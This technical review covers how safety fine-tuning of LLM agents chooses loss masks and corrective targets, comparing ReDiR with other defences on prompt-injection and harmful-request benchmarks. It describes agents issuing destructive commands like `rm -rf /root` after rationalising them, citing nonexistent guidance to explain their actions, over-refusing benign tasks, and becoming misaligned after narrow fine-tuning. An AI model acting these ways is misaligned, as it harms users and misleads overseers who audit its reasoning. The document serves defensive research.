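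A developer can check before training whether an instruction works. Fu and colleagues measured each instruction's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the instruction turns the model's unsafe response into a safe one. They compared three instructions on each of three models, and the flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, the instructions with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful responses after training. A developer could measure the same rate for ReDiR's explicit view by counting how often a model that acts unsafely in the original conversation declines once the goal is explicit.

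The targets also keep the model's wording from the explicit version. A target might decline "the request to run `rm -rf /root`" although the user in the saved conversation only asked for a loop. Full correction trains the model to infer that request from the scattered evidence, which is the purpose of the defence. Action-only correction would not train this step.

### Comparing the model's own output with the target

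Dai and colleagues pair each saved state with the accepted targets for the same task. They then let the base model respond to the saved state, without the explicit goal, and choose a route by comparing its output with the safe behaviour they want. The rule sets S, the positions in the target that count toward the loss:

$$S=\begin{cases}\varnothing & \text{if the output safely ends the task (NONE)}\\[2pt] S_{\text{term}} & \text{if it declines but does not validly end the task (TERMINATE)}\\[2pt] S_{\text{full}} & \text{otherwise (FULL)}\end{cases}$$

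S_term contains the tokens of the call that ends the task, and S_full contains the whole target. The loss mask is 1 at positions in S and 0 elsewhere. The table below applies the rule to the three outputs from the opening example, using the ten-token target given there.

| Output | What the model did | Route | Positions in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | Declined and called `finish` | NONE | None |
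| Contradictory refusal | Declined but issued `rm -rf /root` | TERMINATE | 6 to 10 |
| Compliance | Agreed and issued `rm -rf /root` | FULL | 1 to 10 |

The TERMINATE route also applies to an output that declines in text but calls no tool, since the agent has not validly ended the task. The number of examples on this route is therefore not the number of contradictory refusals.

TERMINATE is a special case of action-only correction in which the target always stops the agent. When an agent picks too broad a tool for a legitimate task, as in the earlier example of tidying a folder, the target needs to contain a narrower tool call. ReDiR builds no such targets.

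Dai and colleagues explain how a judge checked the targets, but not who or what judged the base model's own outputs to assign the routes. This gap is important because judges are unreliable on the label that separates TERMINATE from FULL.

Other pipelines use different criteria to choose the supervision. For example, *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes one that chooses between two teacher models based on whether the prompt is harmful or an ordinary task, regardless of what was wrong with the output.

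### How most of the action-only examples disappeared

Only 38 of the 76 usable states belonged to a task with an accepted target. Each state could have up to three targets, which gave 74 state-target pairs. The rule assigned 47 pairs to FULL, 22 to TERMINATE and five to NONE. Nearly a third of the pairs that needed correction needed it only in the action.

| Stage | Number | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
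| States saved before the model's response | 78 | 43 |
| States where the harm had not yet happened | 76 | 43 |
| Candidate targets | 440 | 55 |
| Accepted targets | 52 | 28 |
| States with at least one accepted target | 38 | 22 |
| Pairs of a state and a target | 74 | 22 |
| Pairs that needed correction | 69 | 21 |
| Final corrective examples | 36 | 21 |

Dai and colleagues then kept one target per state, so that states with several targets would not dominate the training. They chose it by the probability the base model gave each target at the point where it commits to an action, but they don't specify whether they kept the more or the less probable target. The final set had 34 full corrections and two action-only corrections, so the action-only share of the corrective examples fell from 32% to 6%.

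Keeping one target per state should not have changed the mix this much. If the route depended only on the model's output, all the targets for a state would have the same route. With at most three targets per state, the 22 TERMINATE pairs would have come from at least eight states, so the final set would have had at least eight action-only examples.

The two states that stayed on the TERMINATE route account for at most six of the 22 pairs, so at least 16 pairs must have belonged to states that also had a FULL pair, which the selection step kept instead. Dai and colleagues don't explain how the same state got different routes. They may have sampled a new output for every pair, or the comparison may have depended on each target's wording.

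If the model declined in some samples and complied in others, full correction was reasonable for that state, since the model sometimes decided unsafely. But a pipeline should base that choice on the outputs, whereas here it was a side effect of choosing between targets.

### Results on attacks and benign tasks

The researchers compared ReDiR with two other defences. ToolShield, which Li and colleagues released with the benchmark, has the agent try its tools in advance and adds the resulting safety lessons to the agent's prompt. MAGE keeps a separate record of the conversation's risks and uses it to judge each action before the agent executes it. The table shows attack success rates for three base models.

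| Tasks | Base model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 295 held-out tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |
| All 365 tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2% | 54.7% | 29.4% | 5.5% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 48.2% | 31.5% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8% | 50.7% | 34.2% | 7.9% |

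The held-out rows are the fairer test because they cover eight kinds of tool environment not used for supervision, including databases, a terminal and shopping sites. The total also includes the 70 file-system tasks, 55 of which supplied the training data. The held-out and total results are close, and Gemma did worse on the file-system tasks, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time, than on the held-out ones. So there is little sign that ReDiR merely memorised its training tasks. However, the held-out attacks are similar in style to the training ones, because the same model rewrote all of them using the same set of techniques.

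Most of the improvement came from deliberate stops. With ReDiR, Qwen validly ended 92.5% of held-out tasks before any harm occurred, Ministral 98.3% and Gemma 85.8%. Without a defence, Ministral did so in 38.3% of tasks, and in another 21% it neither stopped safely nor completed the attack. In their tests of other models, Li and colleagues traced 74% of such cases to technical errors.

The comparison with ToolShield is not entirely fair, because ToolShield is supposed to explore every new tool before deployment, but Dai and colleagues let it learn only from the 55 file-system tasks. It lowered attack success by 8 to 17 percentage points across all 365 tasks, while Li and colleagues report an average reduction of 30 points with other models. The restriction can't fully explain the smaller reduction, since even on the file-system tasks, attack success against Qwen fell only from 75.7% to 66.7%.

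In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a later defence called DART lowered average attack success on the same benchmark from 84% to 25% across six models, compared with 55% for ToolShield. ReDiR's final rates are lower, but its base models also started lower, so we can't tell from these figures which defence is better.

Dai and colleagues also tested ReDiR on AgentDojo, a benchmark where the user's request is legitimate and the attack comes from instructions planted in tool results. The table gives the attack success rate and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

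| Base model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ReDiR | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 17.1% | 11.8% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.1% | 3.5% | 27.8% | 26.7% |

These gains are much smaller, perhaps partly because every corrective example teaches the agent to stop, while the best response to a planted instruction is to ignore it and carry on with the user's task. MAGE reduced attack success to about 1% or less on all three models, but it interfered more with legitimate work. With Qwen, for example, it lowered the completion rate to 69.1%.

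Neither ReDiR nor ToolShield caused unnecessary refusals on 50 benign tasks. MAGE caused at least one refusal in three of ten PostgreSQL tasks and two of ten terminal tasks. Zero refusals in 50 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The count also covers only refusals, so it would not include benign tasks that an agent failed in some other way.

### The source of the targets

In ReDiR, the base model writes its own targets. Dai and colleagues tested whether other models would write better ones. They kept Qwen3.5-9B as the base model, changed which model wrote the targets, and measured attack success on 30 harmful tasks. They also gave the trained system saved states from training and held-out tasks, and counted how often it safely ended the task or explicitly refused.

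| Source of the targets | Attack success | Safe responses, training states | Safe responses, held-out states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (same model) | 0.0% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.3% | 83.8% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.3% | 83.8% | 67.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.7% | 66.3% | 55.7% |

The top two sources differ by one successful attack, which is too little to rank them. The gap to Kimi-K2.5 is 11 attacks out of 30, which is harder to dismiss. Kimi's targets also gave the worst results on the training states, so the encoder had trouble learning them. DeepSeek's targets worked as well as the larger Qwen's on the training states but transferred less well to new tasks.

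Dai and colleagues attribute the pattern to compatibility. The encoder has to steer a frozen model towards the target, which is easier if the target resembles what the model would write anyway. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may handle unfamiliar wording better, but training on such targets can weaken the model's reasoning. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on safety data from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 percentage points.

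When a model already declines in its own words, the refusing part of a same-model target adds little to the loss, so action-only correction, which masks that part, avoids only a little unnecessary training. In the ten-token example, the five tokens before `finish` account for 0.91 of the total loss of 4.20. Masking would avoid more with a target from another model, because its wording would be less familiar, but such a target would also bring back the drawback of teacher forcing.

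### No test of the routing itself

Dai and colleagues did not test how ReDiR's choice between no correction, action-only correction and full correction affects its results, so the results cannot be credited to that choice. They varied the encoder, the source of the targets, the number of vectors and the extra weight on certain tokens, but never trained a version that used full correction for every example.

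Even that experiment would reveal little with the final dataset, because switching everything to full correction would change only two of the 36 corrective examples. Adding back the states that needed no correction would add two more. Apart from its token weights, ReDiR as trained is very close to uniform supervision on carefully chosen targets. Its results suggest that a few dozen such targets can make an agent much safer, but they provide almost no evidence about action-only correction. A better test would have trained one version on only the actions in the 22 TERMINATE pairs and another on their full targets.

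### A decision procedure

A developer can keep the useful parts of ReDiR's method without losing action-only examples by choosing between no correction, action-only correction and full correction for each state before building any targets.

1. Save the conversation exactly as the model sees it before it responds. Drop the example if the harm has already happened, or if the conversation doesn't contain the rule or evidence that makes the action wrong.

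2. Sample several outputs from the saved state, with the same prompt, tools and settings as in deployment. A model that complies 20% of the time will appear safe in 80% of single samples, but in only about 17% of sets of eight.

3. Label each action with a program that reads the tool call as the model wrote it. Use a judge to label the decision from the reasoning and text, and have a person check every output that the judge labels as a refusal with a wrong action.

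4. Choose full correction if any sample shows an unsafe decision or if its label remains in doubt. Do the same if the model refused only after it had made the harmful call.

5. Choose action-only correction if the model decided safely in every sample, stated that decision before acting, and still produced a wrong action in at least one.

6. Choose no correction if both the decision and the action were safe in every sample. These states need no target, which saves the cost of generating and checking one.

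7. For the remaining states, show the same model the task with its goal made explicit, sample several candidates, and check their structure and meaning. If few pass, add an instruction to refuse and measure its flip rate. If that also fails, try a larger model from the same family before an unrelated one.

8. Make sure the target's action fits the fault. A harmful request usually calls for an action that ends the task, while a legitimate request with an overly broad tool call needs a narrower call.

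9. Keep one target per state, without letting the choice of target change the route. Count the examples on each route after every filter, and collect more states if action-only examples have become too rare to affect the training.

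## Turning the choice into a training loss

Once the pipeline has chosen a route for each example, it has a loss mask for each target. Two pipelines with identical masks can still train very different models, because the loss also depends on how they average over tokens, how much extra weight they give to some tokens, and what text the model reads before it predicts the action.

### Three ways to average the loss

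A pipeline can average the loss over several examples in at least three ways. Dai and colleagues average within each example and then across examples, so every example counts equally. *ROSS* averages over all supervised tokens in the dataset, so every supervised token counts equally. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also pools tokens across the dataset, but divides their total loss by the number of all target tokens, including the masked ones. Its method, TOSS, masks the tokens most likely to teach harmful behaviour.

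All three rules add up the losses of the supervised tokens after multiplying each by a weight:

$$L=\sum_{i}\sum_{t\in S_i} a_i\,\ell_{it}$$

Here ℓ_it is the loss at position t of target i, S_i is the set of supervised positions in that target, and a_i is its weight. Suppose a dataset has two targets of 200 tokens each. The first needs full correction, so all 200 tokens are supervised. The second needs action-only correction, so only the 10 tokens of its action are supervised. In the table, N is the number of examples, n_i is the number of supervised tokens in target i, and T_i is the target's full length.

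| Averaging rule | Weight a_i | Token in the full correction | Token in the action-only correction | Action-only example's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each example, then across examples | 1/(N × n_i) | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Over all supervised tokens | 1/(sum of n) | 1/210 | 1/210 | 4.8% |
| Over all target tokens | 1/(sum of T) | 1/400 | 1/400 | 4.8% |

Under the first rule, the action-only example has as much weight as the full correction, so each of its tokens counts 20 times as much as a token in the full correction. Under the other two rules, it has little influence because it supplies only 10 of the 210 supervised tokens, or 4.8%. Its real effect will be somewhat larger than that, because a model that issues the wrong action gives the right one a low probability, which makes the loss on those tokens high.

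The full correction also includes its own action in the loss. If that action is also 10 tokens long, actions carry 52.5% of the total weight under the first rule and 9.5% under the other two, compared with 5% if the pipeline supervised both targets in full. So with pooled averaging, action-only correction removes nearly half the tokens from the loss but leaves most of the weight on reasoning and messages.

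The first rule, which ReDiR used, makes sense when action-only examples are rare. Only two of ReDiR's 36 examples were action-only. With the lengths assumed here, those two would carry 5.6% of the weight under the first rule and 0.3% under pooled averaging. But the first rule magnifies labelling mistakes, because each example wrongly labelled as action-only would count as much as a sound full correction.

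The second and third rules give the same relative weights and differ only in the size of the total loss. In the example, the third rule's loss is 52.5% of the second's. This difference would hardly matter if the corrective loss were the only one, because Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, but it matters once the developer adds a retention term. Dai and colleagues multiply their retention term by 3. With a corrective loss 52.5% as large, that multiplier would act like one of about 5.7, which would hold the model closer to its original behaviour and weaken the corrections.

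TOSS masks only 10% of the target tokens, so including them in the divisor changes the loss by about a tenth. The action-only target in the example masks 95%, so good results with TOSS don't show that its divisor would work for action-only correction.

Liu and colleagues also count masked tokens, but separately for each agent run. Their rule gives the same weights as TOSS's in the example because the two targets are equally long. If the action-only target had 50 tokens, TOSS would give every supervised token a weight of 1/250. Averaging within each run and then weighting the runs equally would give each supervised token 1/400 in the long target and 1/100 in the short one.

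Batch size can also change the rule. A program may average over the supervised tokens in each batch, the few examples a model learns from at a time, instead of the whole dataset. With one example per batch, this averaging turns *ROSS*'s rule into ReDiR's, and an action-only example again counts as much as a full correction.

### Extra weight on chosen tokens

A mask treats every supervised token alike, but some of them matter more than others. Dai and colleagues give each supervised token its own weight w:

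$$L_{\text{safe}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{j\in S_i} w_{ij}\,\log p(\tilde y_{ij}\mid c_i,\,\tilde y_{i,<j})}{\sum_{j\in S_i} w_{ij}}$$

Here c_i is the saved conversation and ỹ_ij is the target's token at position j. The weight is 4 for the first 16 tokens of the target's reasoning and for the tokens that open the action and name `finish`, and 1 for all other supervised tokens.

In a fully supervised 200-token target, giving 16 opening tokens and 4 action tokens a weight of 4 raises their combined share of the loss weight from 10% (20/200) to 31% (80/260). Each other token's share falls from 1/200 to 1/260 because the loss is divided by the sum of the weights. Extra weight therefore shifts emphasis within an example without making the example count for more. An action-only target has no supervised opening tokens, so only the action tokens get extra weight. If 4 of its 10 supervised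 tokens have weight 4, their share rises from 40% to 73% (16/22).

Dai and colleagues tested these choices with Qwen3.5-9B on 30 harmful tasks, changing one setting at a time.

| Tokens with extra weight | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the reasoning | No extra weight | 33.3% |
| | First 8 tokens at weight 4 | 43.3% |
| | First 16 tokens at weight 4 (chosen) | 0.0% |
| | First 32 tokens at weight 4 | 3.3% |
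| Start of the action and tool name | Weight 1 | 20.0% |
| | Weight 2 | 6.7% |
| | Weight 4 (chosen) | 0.0% |
| | Weight 8 | 10.0% |

Both kinds of extra weight seem to help. Ten more attacks succeeded without the extra weight on the opening tokens, and six more without the extra weight on the action tokens. Smaller differences are less reliable, because each task is worth 3.3 percentage points. The gap between weights 4 and 8 on the action tokens is three attacks, which could easily be chance.

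The zeros are probably also too favourable, because Dai and colleagues used these results to choose the settings. In a separate test on 30 tasks from the same three kinds of tool environment, two attacks succeeded against the chosen version.

The result for the opening tokens is relevant to routing because it suggests that when a model's decision is unsafe, training has to change how its reasoning begins. A third of the attacks succeeded until the first words of the reasoning were given more weight, even though the loss already covered the whole target and gave the action tokens extra weight. Action-only correction masks those first words, so it suits only a model whose reasoning already begins safely. Almost all the corrective examples were full corrections, so the tests don't show which weights would work best for action-only ones.

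### Separate averages for each part of the output

Another option is to average the loss within each part of an output before combining the parts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) does this for a guardrail, a classifier that labels a user's prompt safe or unsafe before the main model answers it. The guardrail first writes the strongest case that the prompt is harmless and the strongest case that it is harmful. It then compares the two, picks the stronger one, and returns a label along with the words that make the prompt unsafe.

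The training loss is

$$L=\lambda_r L_r+\lambda_w L_w+\lambda_y L_y+\lambda_e L_e+\lambda_{\text{syn}} L_{\text{syn}}+\lambda_a L_a$$

The first five terms are average losses for the reasoning, the winner, the label, the explanation and the fixed formatting. Each λ sets the weight of its part. The last term encourages the model's internal representation of the comparison to match that of the correct hypothesis and, for unsafe prompts, that of the explanation.

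A 200-token output might have 170 tokens of reasoning, one for the winner, one for the label, eight for the explanation and 20 for formatting. Averaging the loss equally over all tokens gives the label 0.5% of the weight. If these five parts had equal λ, the label would get 20% of their combined weight, and the 170 reasoning tokens would share another 20%.

The table shows F1 scores on unsafe prompts when the training and test data came from the same source. F1 is high only if the classifier catches most unsafe prompts and rarely flags safe ones.

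| Dataset | No reasoning, ordinary loss | Two-sided reasoning, ordinary loss | Two-sided reasoning, component loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 83.94 | 77.83 | 87.09 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.95 | 84.02 | 88.87 |
| ToxicChat | 81.25 | 70.80 | 82.16 |

With the ordinary loss, adding reasoning made the classifier worse on all three datasets. The component loss more than made up for the drop. Islam and colleagues also ran tests on other datasets and on the explanations. Across all the tests, the component loss did better in 17 of 18 comparisons each for two-sided reasoning and for a simpler style of reasoning.

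Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging each part separately. The extra alignment term doesn't explain the improvement, since the scores in the last column would be 87.75, 88.60 and 83.64 without it. Islam and colleagues also found that the exact λ values made little difference.

A pipeline for agents could use the same method with separate averages for the reasoning, the action and the message. Action-only correction would then set λ to zero for the reasoning and message. A small positive value for the reasoning would be a compromise when it's unclear whether the decision was safe. But Islam and colleagues tested a guardrail classifier, whose label is the result that matters. An agent also has to produce the reasoning that leads to its action, so it may need more weight on reasoning than the guardrail did.

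### The text that comes before the action

Action-only correction in ReDiR uses teacher forcing, so the model learns which action to take after the target's reasoning, which may differ from the reasoning the model would write itself.

The mismatch can make training look unnecessary when it is not. ReDiR's targets come from the same base model, which called `finish` after writing the target's reasoning. Given that reasoning again, the model may already assign `finish` a high probability, even though the original conversation is less explicit about the harmful goal.

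Suppose the model gives `finish` a probability of 0.90 after the target's reasoning but only 0.05 after its own refusal. The loss on `finish` would be 0.11 after the target's reasoning and 3.00 after the refusal. Training raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the increase would be proportional to 0.10 after the target's reasoning, compared with 0.95 after the refusal. An example that uses the target's reasoning would therefore have almost no effect on the fault it should correct.

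Full correction reduces this problem because it also trains the model to write the target's reasoning. As that reasoning becomes more likely, the action learned after it becomes more useful. Action-only correction does not train the reasoning directly.

For a contradictory refusal, a pipeline could avoid the mismatch by keeping the model's own words and replacing only the command. The new target would be the model's refusal followed by `finish`, with a mask of zero on the refusal. This would train the model to take the right action after the same text that led to the wrong one. Sampling several refusals and adding the correct action to each would cover more of the model's wordings.

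A training example should also include the same text from earlier turns that the agent will see in deployment. Otherwise, the model may learn to rely on text that it will not have. In two of Liu and colleagues' three test environments, the agent saw its earlier actions and their results but not its earlier reasoning. In the third, it saw the reasoning too.

### Masking a faulty sentence or rewriting it

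A mask can also remove a fault from an otherwise good target. Liu and colleagues collected successful runs from agents whose prompts included a skill, a package of instructions for a type of task. They then trained the same model on those runs with the skill removed from the prompt. ReDiR similarly generates targets with the goal made explicit, then trains on the original conversation.

Some targets refer to instructions that are no longer there. One agent wrote, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." After ordinary fine-tuning on such runs, models cited missing guidance in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. These references give a false account of why the agent acted, which makes the agent harder to audit.

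Telling the model not to mention the skill raised the share of runs that mentioned it from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 household tasks. Some outputs now cited the instruction itself, which was also removed before training.

Liu and colleagues' CGSI uses a small classifier to find the faulty sentences. Its inputs are the model's internal representation of each sentence and how much more likely the sentence is when the skill is in the prompt than when it isn't. The researchers compared masking the faulty sentences, having another model rewrite them, and reducing their weight to no less than a quarter of its original value. The table shows the percentage of test runs that still cited missing guidance. Its reduced-weight figures for household tasks combine the two published test groups.

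| Model and task | No treatment | Reduced weight | Masking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, household tasks | 16.1% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, shopping | 46.0% | 28.4% | 3.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, visual puzzles | 15.8% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 33.9% | 11.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shopping | 12.2% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, visual puzzles | 37.3% | 28.5% | 10.3% | 6.0% |

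Masking worked even though it covered only 0.08% to 1.21% of the target tokens for the 4B model. When the researchers masked the same number of randomly chosen sentences in the shopping data, 49.4% of test runs still cited missing guidance. So the improvement came from masking the faulty sentences, not from training on fewer tokens. Reducing the weight of those sentences helped less than masking them because the model was still trained, though less strongly, to write them.

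Neither masking nor rewriting was consistently better. Task success rates were mostly close. The largest gap was on the puzzles with the 4B model, which solved 16.75% after masking, 9.75% after rewriting, and 13.25% with neither. Each figure comes from a single training run, so even this gap may partly reflect chance. Masking was cheaper because it needed no calls to another model once the classifier existed, while rewriting the 2,281 puzzle runs for the 9B model cost about $165 in such calls.

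Masking and rewriting also differ in what the model reads during training. Masking leaves the faulty sentence in the text, so the model still predicts later tokens from it. When the sentence is rewritten, the program rebuilds the later context with the new version, which the model also learns to write. Masking is enough when an agent can omit the sentence, as with "According to the task guidance". If the sentence contains the unsafe decision, masking isn't enough, because it doesn't show the model a safe decision to make instead.

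Further training may not remove the fault. Liu and colleagues gave some of the models 60 updates of reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success. The untreated models improved at their tasks but still cited missing guidance 69% to 86% as often as before.

### Faults in the mask and how they show

Judges and parsers usually mark a span by its character positions, which the program must convert to token positions. The boundaries don't always match, since one token may contain both the full stop of a sentence and the line break after it. Liu and colleagues mask a token only if it lies entirely inside a faulty sentence. They always supervise the action, the formatting tags and the end-of-turn marker.

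Action-only correction needs the opposite boundary rule. The marked span is now the part to train on, so the program should supervise any token that overlaps it. If it supervised only tokens entirely inside the span, it could leave out a token that joins a line break to the tool's name. In the earlier ten-token example, leaving out `finish` would lower the average loss from 0.66 to 0.075. Training would look successful, but the model would get no direct signal about which tool to call.

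| Fault | Effect on training | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The mask omits the action's first token | The model learns the arguments but not the choice of tool | The loss is very low from the start, but the wrong calls continue |
| The mask starts and ends one token too early | The model gets no training on the end-of-output token | The agent may keep writing after its call |
| The mask is empty, with averaging within each example | The program divides by zero | The loss becomes "not a number" |
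| The mask is empty, with averaging over supervised tokens | The example has no effect | The loss looks normal, but fewer examples contribute than expected |
| The mask is empty, with averaging over all target tokens | The example adds only to the divisor | The loss is lower than expected |
| The program cuts long conversations at the end | The target loses its action | Empty masks occur mainly in the longest examples |
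| The program averages over each batch separately | The weight of action-only examples varies | Results change with the batch size |
| The program doesn't rebuild later turns after a rewrite | The model reads the old sentence as context | The old sentence appears in the decoded text of later turns |

An empty mask is easy to miss under pooled averaging because the other examples keep the loss looking normal. *ROSS* rejects any example that has no supervised span or whose tokens don't line up with the source text.

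Developers can find most of the remaining faults by recording the number of examples and supervised tokens, and the total weight, for each route in every batch. They should also decode the first and last supervised tokens of several examples. In an action-only example, the first token should open the action and the last should end the output.

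## What happens when an unsafe output is left uncorrected

Every selective pipeline leaves some outputs uncorrected, and some of those will be unsafe. The amount of harm depends on whether the pipeline drops them from the loss, trains on them as if they were correct, or uses a retention term to hold the model to its original predictions.

### Three ways to leave an output alone

Suppose an agent decides to delete `/root` in 30% of runs, and the pipeline mistakes one of the unsafe outputs for a safe one. The table shows how each treatment changes this rate, both at the start of training and after corrections to other examples have lowered it to 5%.

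| Treatment of the unsafe output | Effect at the start | Effect once other corrections have lowered the rate to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it from the loss | None | None |
| Train on it as a target | Raises the rate above 30% | Raises the rate above 5% |
| Apply a retention term to it | None | Pulls the rate back towards 30% |

Dropping the output is the mildest mistake, since it gives the model no push towards the fault and other corrections may still reduce it.

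Training on an uncorrected unsafe output reinforces the unsafe decision. In a toy model with two possible decisions, one training step of size 1 would raise the unsafe decision's probability from 30% to about 46%, and repeating the example would raise it further.

Training a model on its own text isn't always harmful. If the pipeline trained on every output it sampled, the updates from safe and unsafe outputs would cancel out on average. If 30% of the outputs were unsafe and a judge first removed 90% of those, only about 4% of the remaining text would be unsafe (0.03/0.73), so training on it would make the model safer. The training is dangerous in states where the judge keeps missing the same fault or the model never produces a safe output to learn from.

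A retention term has no effect until other corrections change the model's behaviour, because the trained model initially matches the original. If those corrections lower the unsafe rate from 30% to 5%, the KL divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.70), or about 0.20. Training can then reduce this penalty by raising the unsafe rate back towards 30%.

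### The retention term in ReDiR

Dai and colleagues drop the outputs that need no correction and apply their retention term only to a separate set of 20 benign examples. Each consists of a conversation and a completion that carries out the user's task, which the researchers fix before training. The term is

$$L_{\text{ret}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\frac{1}{|J_b|}\sum_{j\in J_b} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta,\phi}(\cdot\mid b,y^b_{<j})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid b,y^b_{<j})\big)$$

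where B is the set of benign examples, y^b is the completion for example b, and J_b is the set of positions compared. At each position, the term compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the encoder's steering. The total loss is L_safe + 3L_ret.

The completion only supplies the text on which the two sets of probabilities are compared. Ordinary training would make that exact wording more likely, but the retention term leaves the model as free to choose other wordings as it was before.

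The direction of the divergence that Dai and colleagues use also suits the purpose, because it heavily penalizes new and unnecessary stops. Suppose the original model would call `finish` at some point in a benign task with 1% probability, and training raises this to 50%. The divergence is about 1.61 in their direction, compared with 0.64 in the other.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar term on benign prompts in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. When they removed it from their full method, over-refusal by Qwen3-8B on the XSTest benchmark rose from 1.2% to 6.6%, while average safety error rose only from 1.88% to 2.25%. The term therefore mainly kept the model from refusing legitimate requests.

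A retention term works well only if its examples are labeled correctly. If one of the 20 benign completions contained an overly broad tool call, training would help preserve that fault. That example would have a coefficient of 3/20 in the total loss, compared with 1/36 for each of ReDiR's corrective examples, though it wouldn't necessarily have five times the effect because the two losses measure different things. A set of 20 completions is easy to check by hand.

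### How unsafe decisions escape correction

The simplest way is a lucky sample. Dai and colleagues' rule compares a single output from the model with the desired behaviour. If the model is unsafe in a fraction u of runs, the probability that n independent samples all look safe is

$$P(\text{no correction})=(1-u)^n.$$

If a state produces unsafe output in 30% of runs, a pipeline that checks one sample will leave it uncorrected 70% of the time. If the pipeline checks eight samples and leaves the state uncorrected only when all eight are safe, this happens about 6% of the time (0.7⁸).

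| Unsafe share of runs | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 30% | 70% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | Below 0.01% |

Eight samples usually catch common faults but miss most rare ones. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 for one that occurs in 1%. An agent that handles thousands of requests a day would still show the 1% fault regularly.

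The judge can also miss an unsafe decision. If it misses a random 10% of unsafe outputs, the chance that the 30% state passes all eight checks rises only from about 6% to 8%. But judges' mistakes are often systematic. A judge that always accepts a certain excuse, such as a claim that access controls will catch anything improper, will accept it in all eight samples. More sampling doesn't help with this, but a second judge or a human reviewer might.

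Finally, a pipeline can correct an unsafe action but not the decision behind it. For example, an agent might write "This directory is protected, but the user insists, so I'll go ahead" and issue the command. A judge may label the decision safe because of the first clause, and the pipeline then trains only on the call to `finish`. This leaves the decision uncorrected, so the agent may pursue the same goal with a different tool. This error is harder to find than a missed example because an audit of uncorrected outputs would not include it.

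### The price of requiring several safe samples

Sampling more often also leads to more unnecessary corrections, because the judge has more chances to flag a safe output by mistake. Suppose a pipeline has 1,000 states, of which 200 produce an unsafe output in 30% of runs and 800 always produce a safe one. The judge catches every unsafe output but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones.

| Rule for correcting a state | Unsafe states missed, out of 200 | Safe states corrected, out of 800 |
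|---|---|---|
| The only sample is flagged | 137 | 16 |
| At least one of eight samples is flagged | 10 | 119 |
| At least two of eight samples are flagged | 46 | 8 |

Moving from one sample to the strict eight-sample rule catches 127 more unsafe states, but it also corrects 103 more safe ones and requires the pipeline to generate and judge eight times as many outputs. Requiring two flags misses fewer unsafe states and corrects fewer safe ones than using a single sample, but it misses more than four times as many unsafe states as the strict rule.

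A developer can get most of the benefit of both eight-sample rules by looking again whenever there is a single flag. Under the strict rule, the pipeline flags about 309 states, and a person could read the flagged outputs in a day or two.

Some extra corrections are worthwhile even when the model is usually safe. If the model's output in a given state is unsafe in 2% of runs, drawing eight samples leads to a correction about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for one sample. The training target then replaces an output that was acceptable in 98% of runs, but it also addresses a real fault. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how much harm the agent could do in the other 2%.

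### Deleting harmful examples or correcting them

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) provides the best evidence on dropping unsafe text. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code led it to speak in favour of harming people.

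Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with 6,849 ordinary chat examples. Epifano chose at random, in advance, which bad answers to delete or correct. In some runs, Epifano deleted the selected examples. In others, another model replaced each selected answer with a correct one to the same question. The remaining examples and the number of training steps stayed the same.

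Each trained model then answered 56 open questions 20 times. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that a judge model rated as misaligned, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

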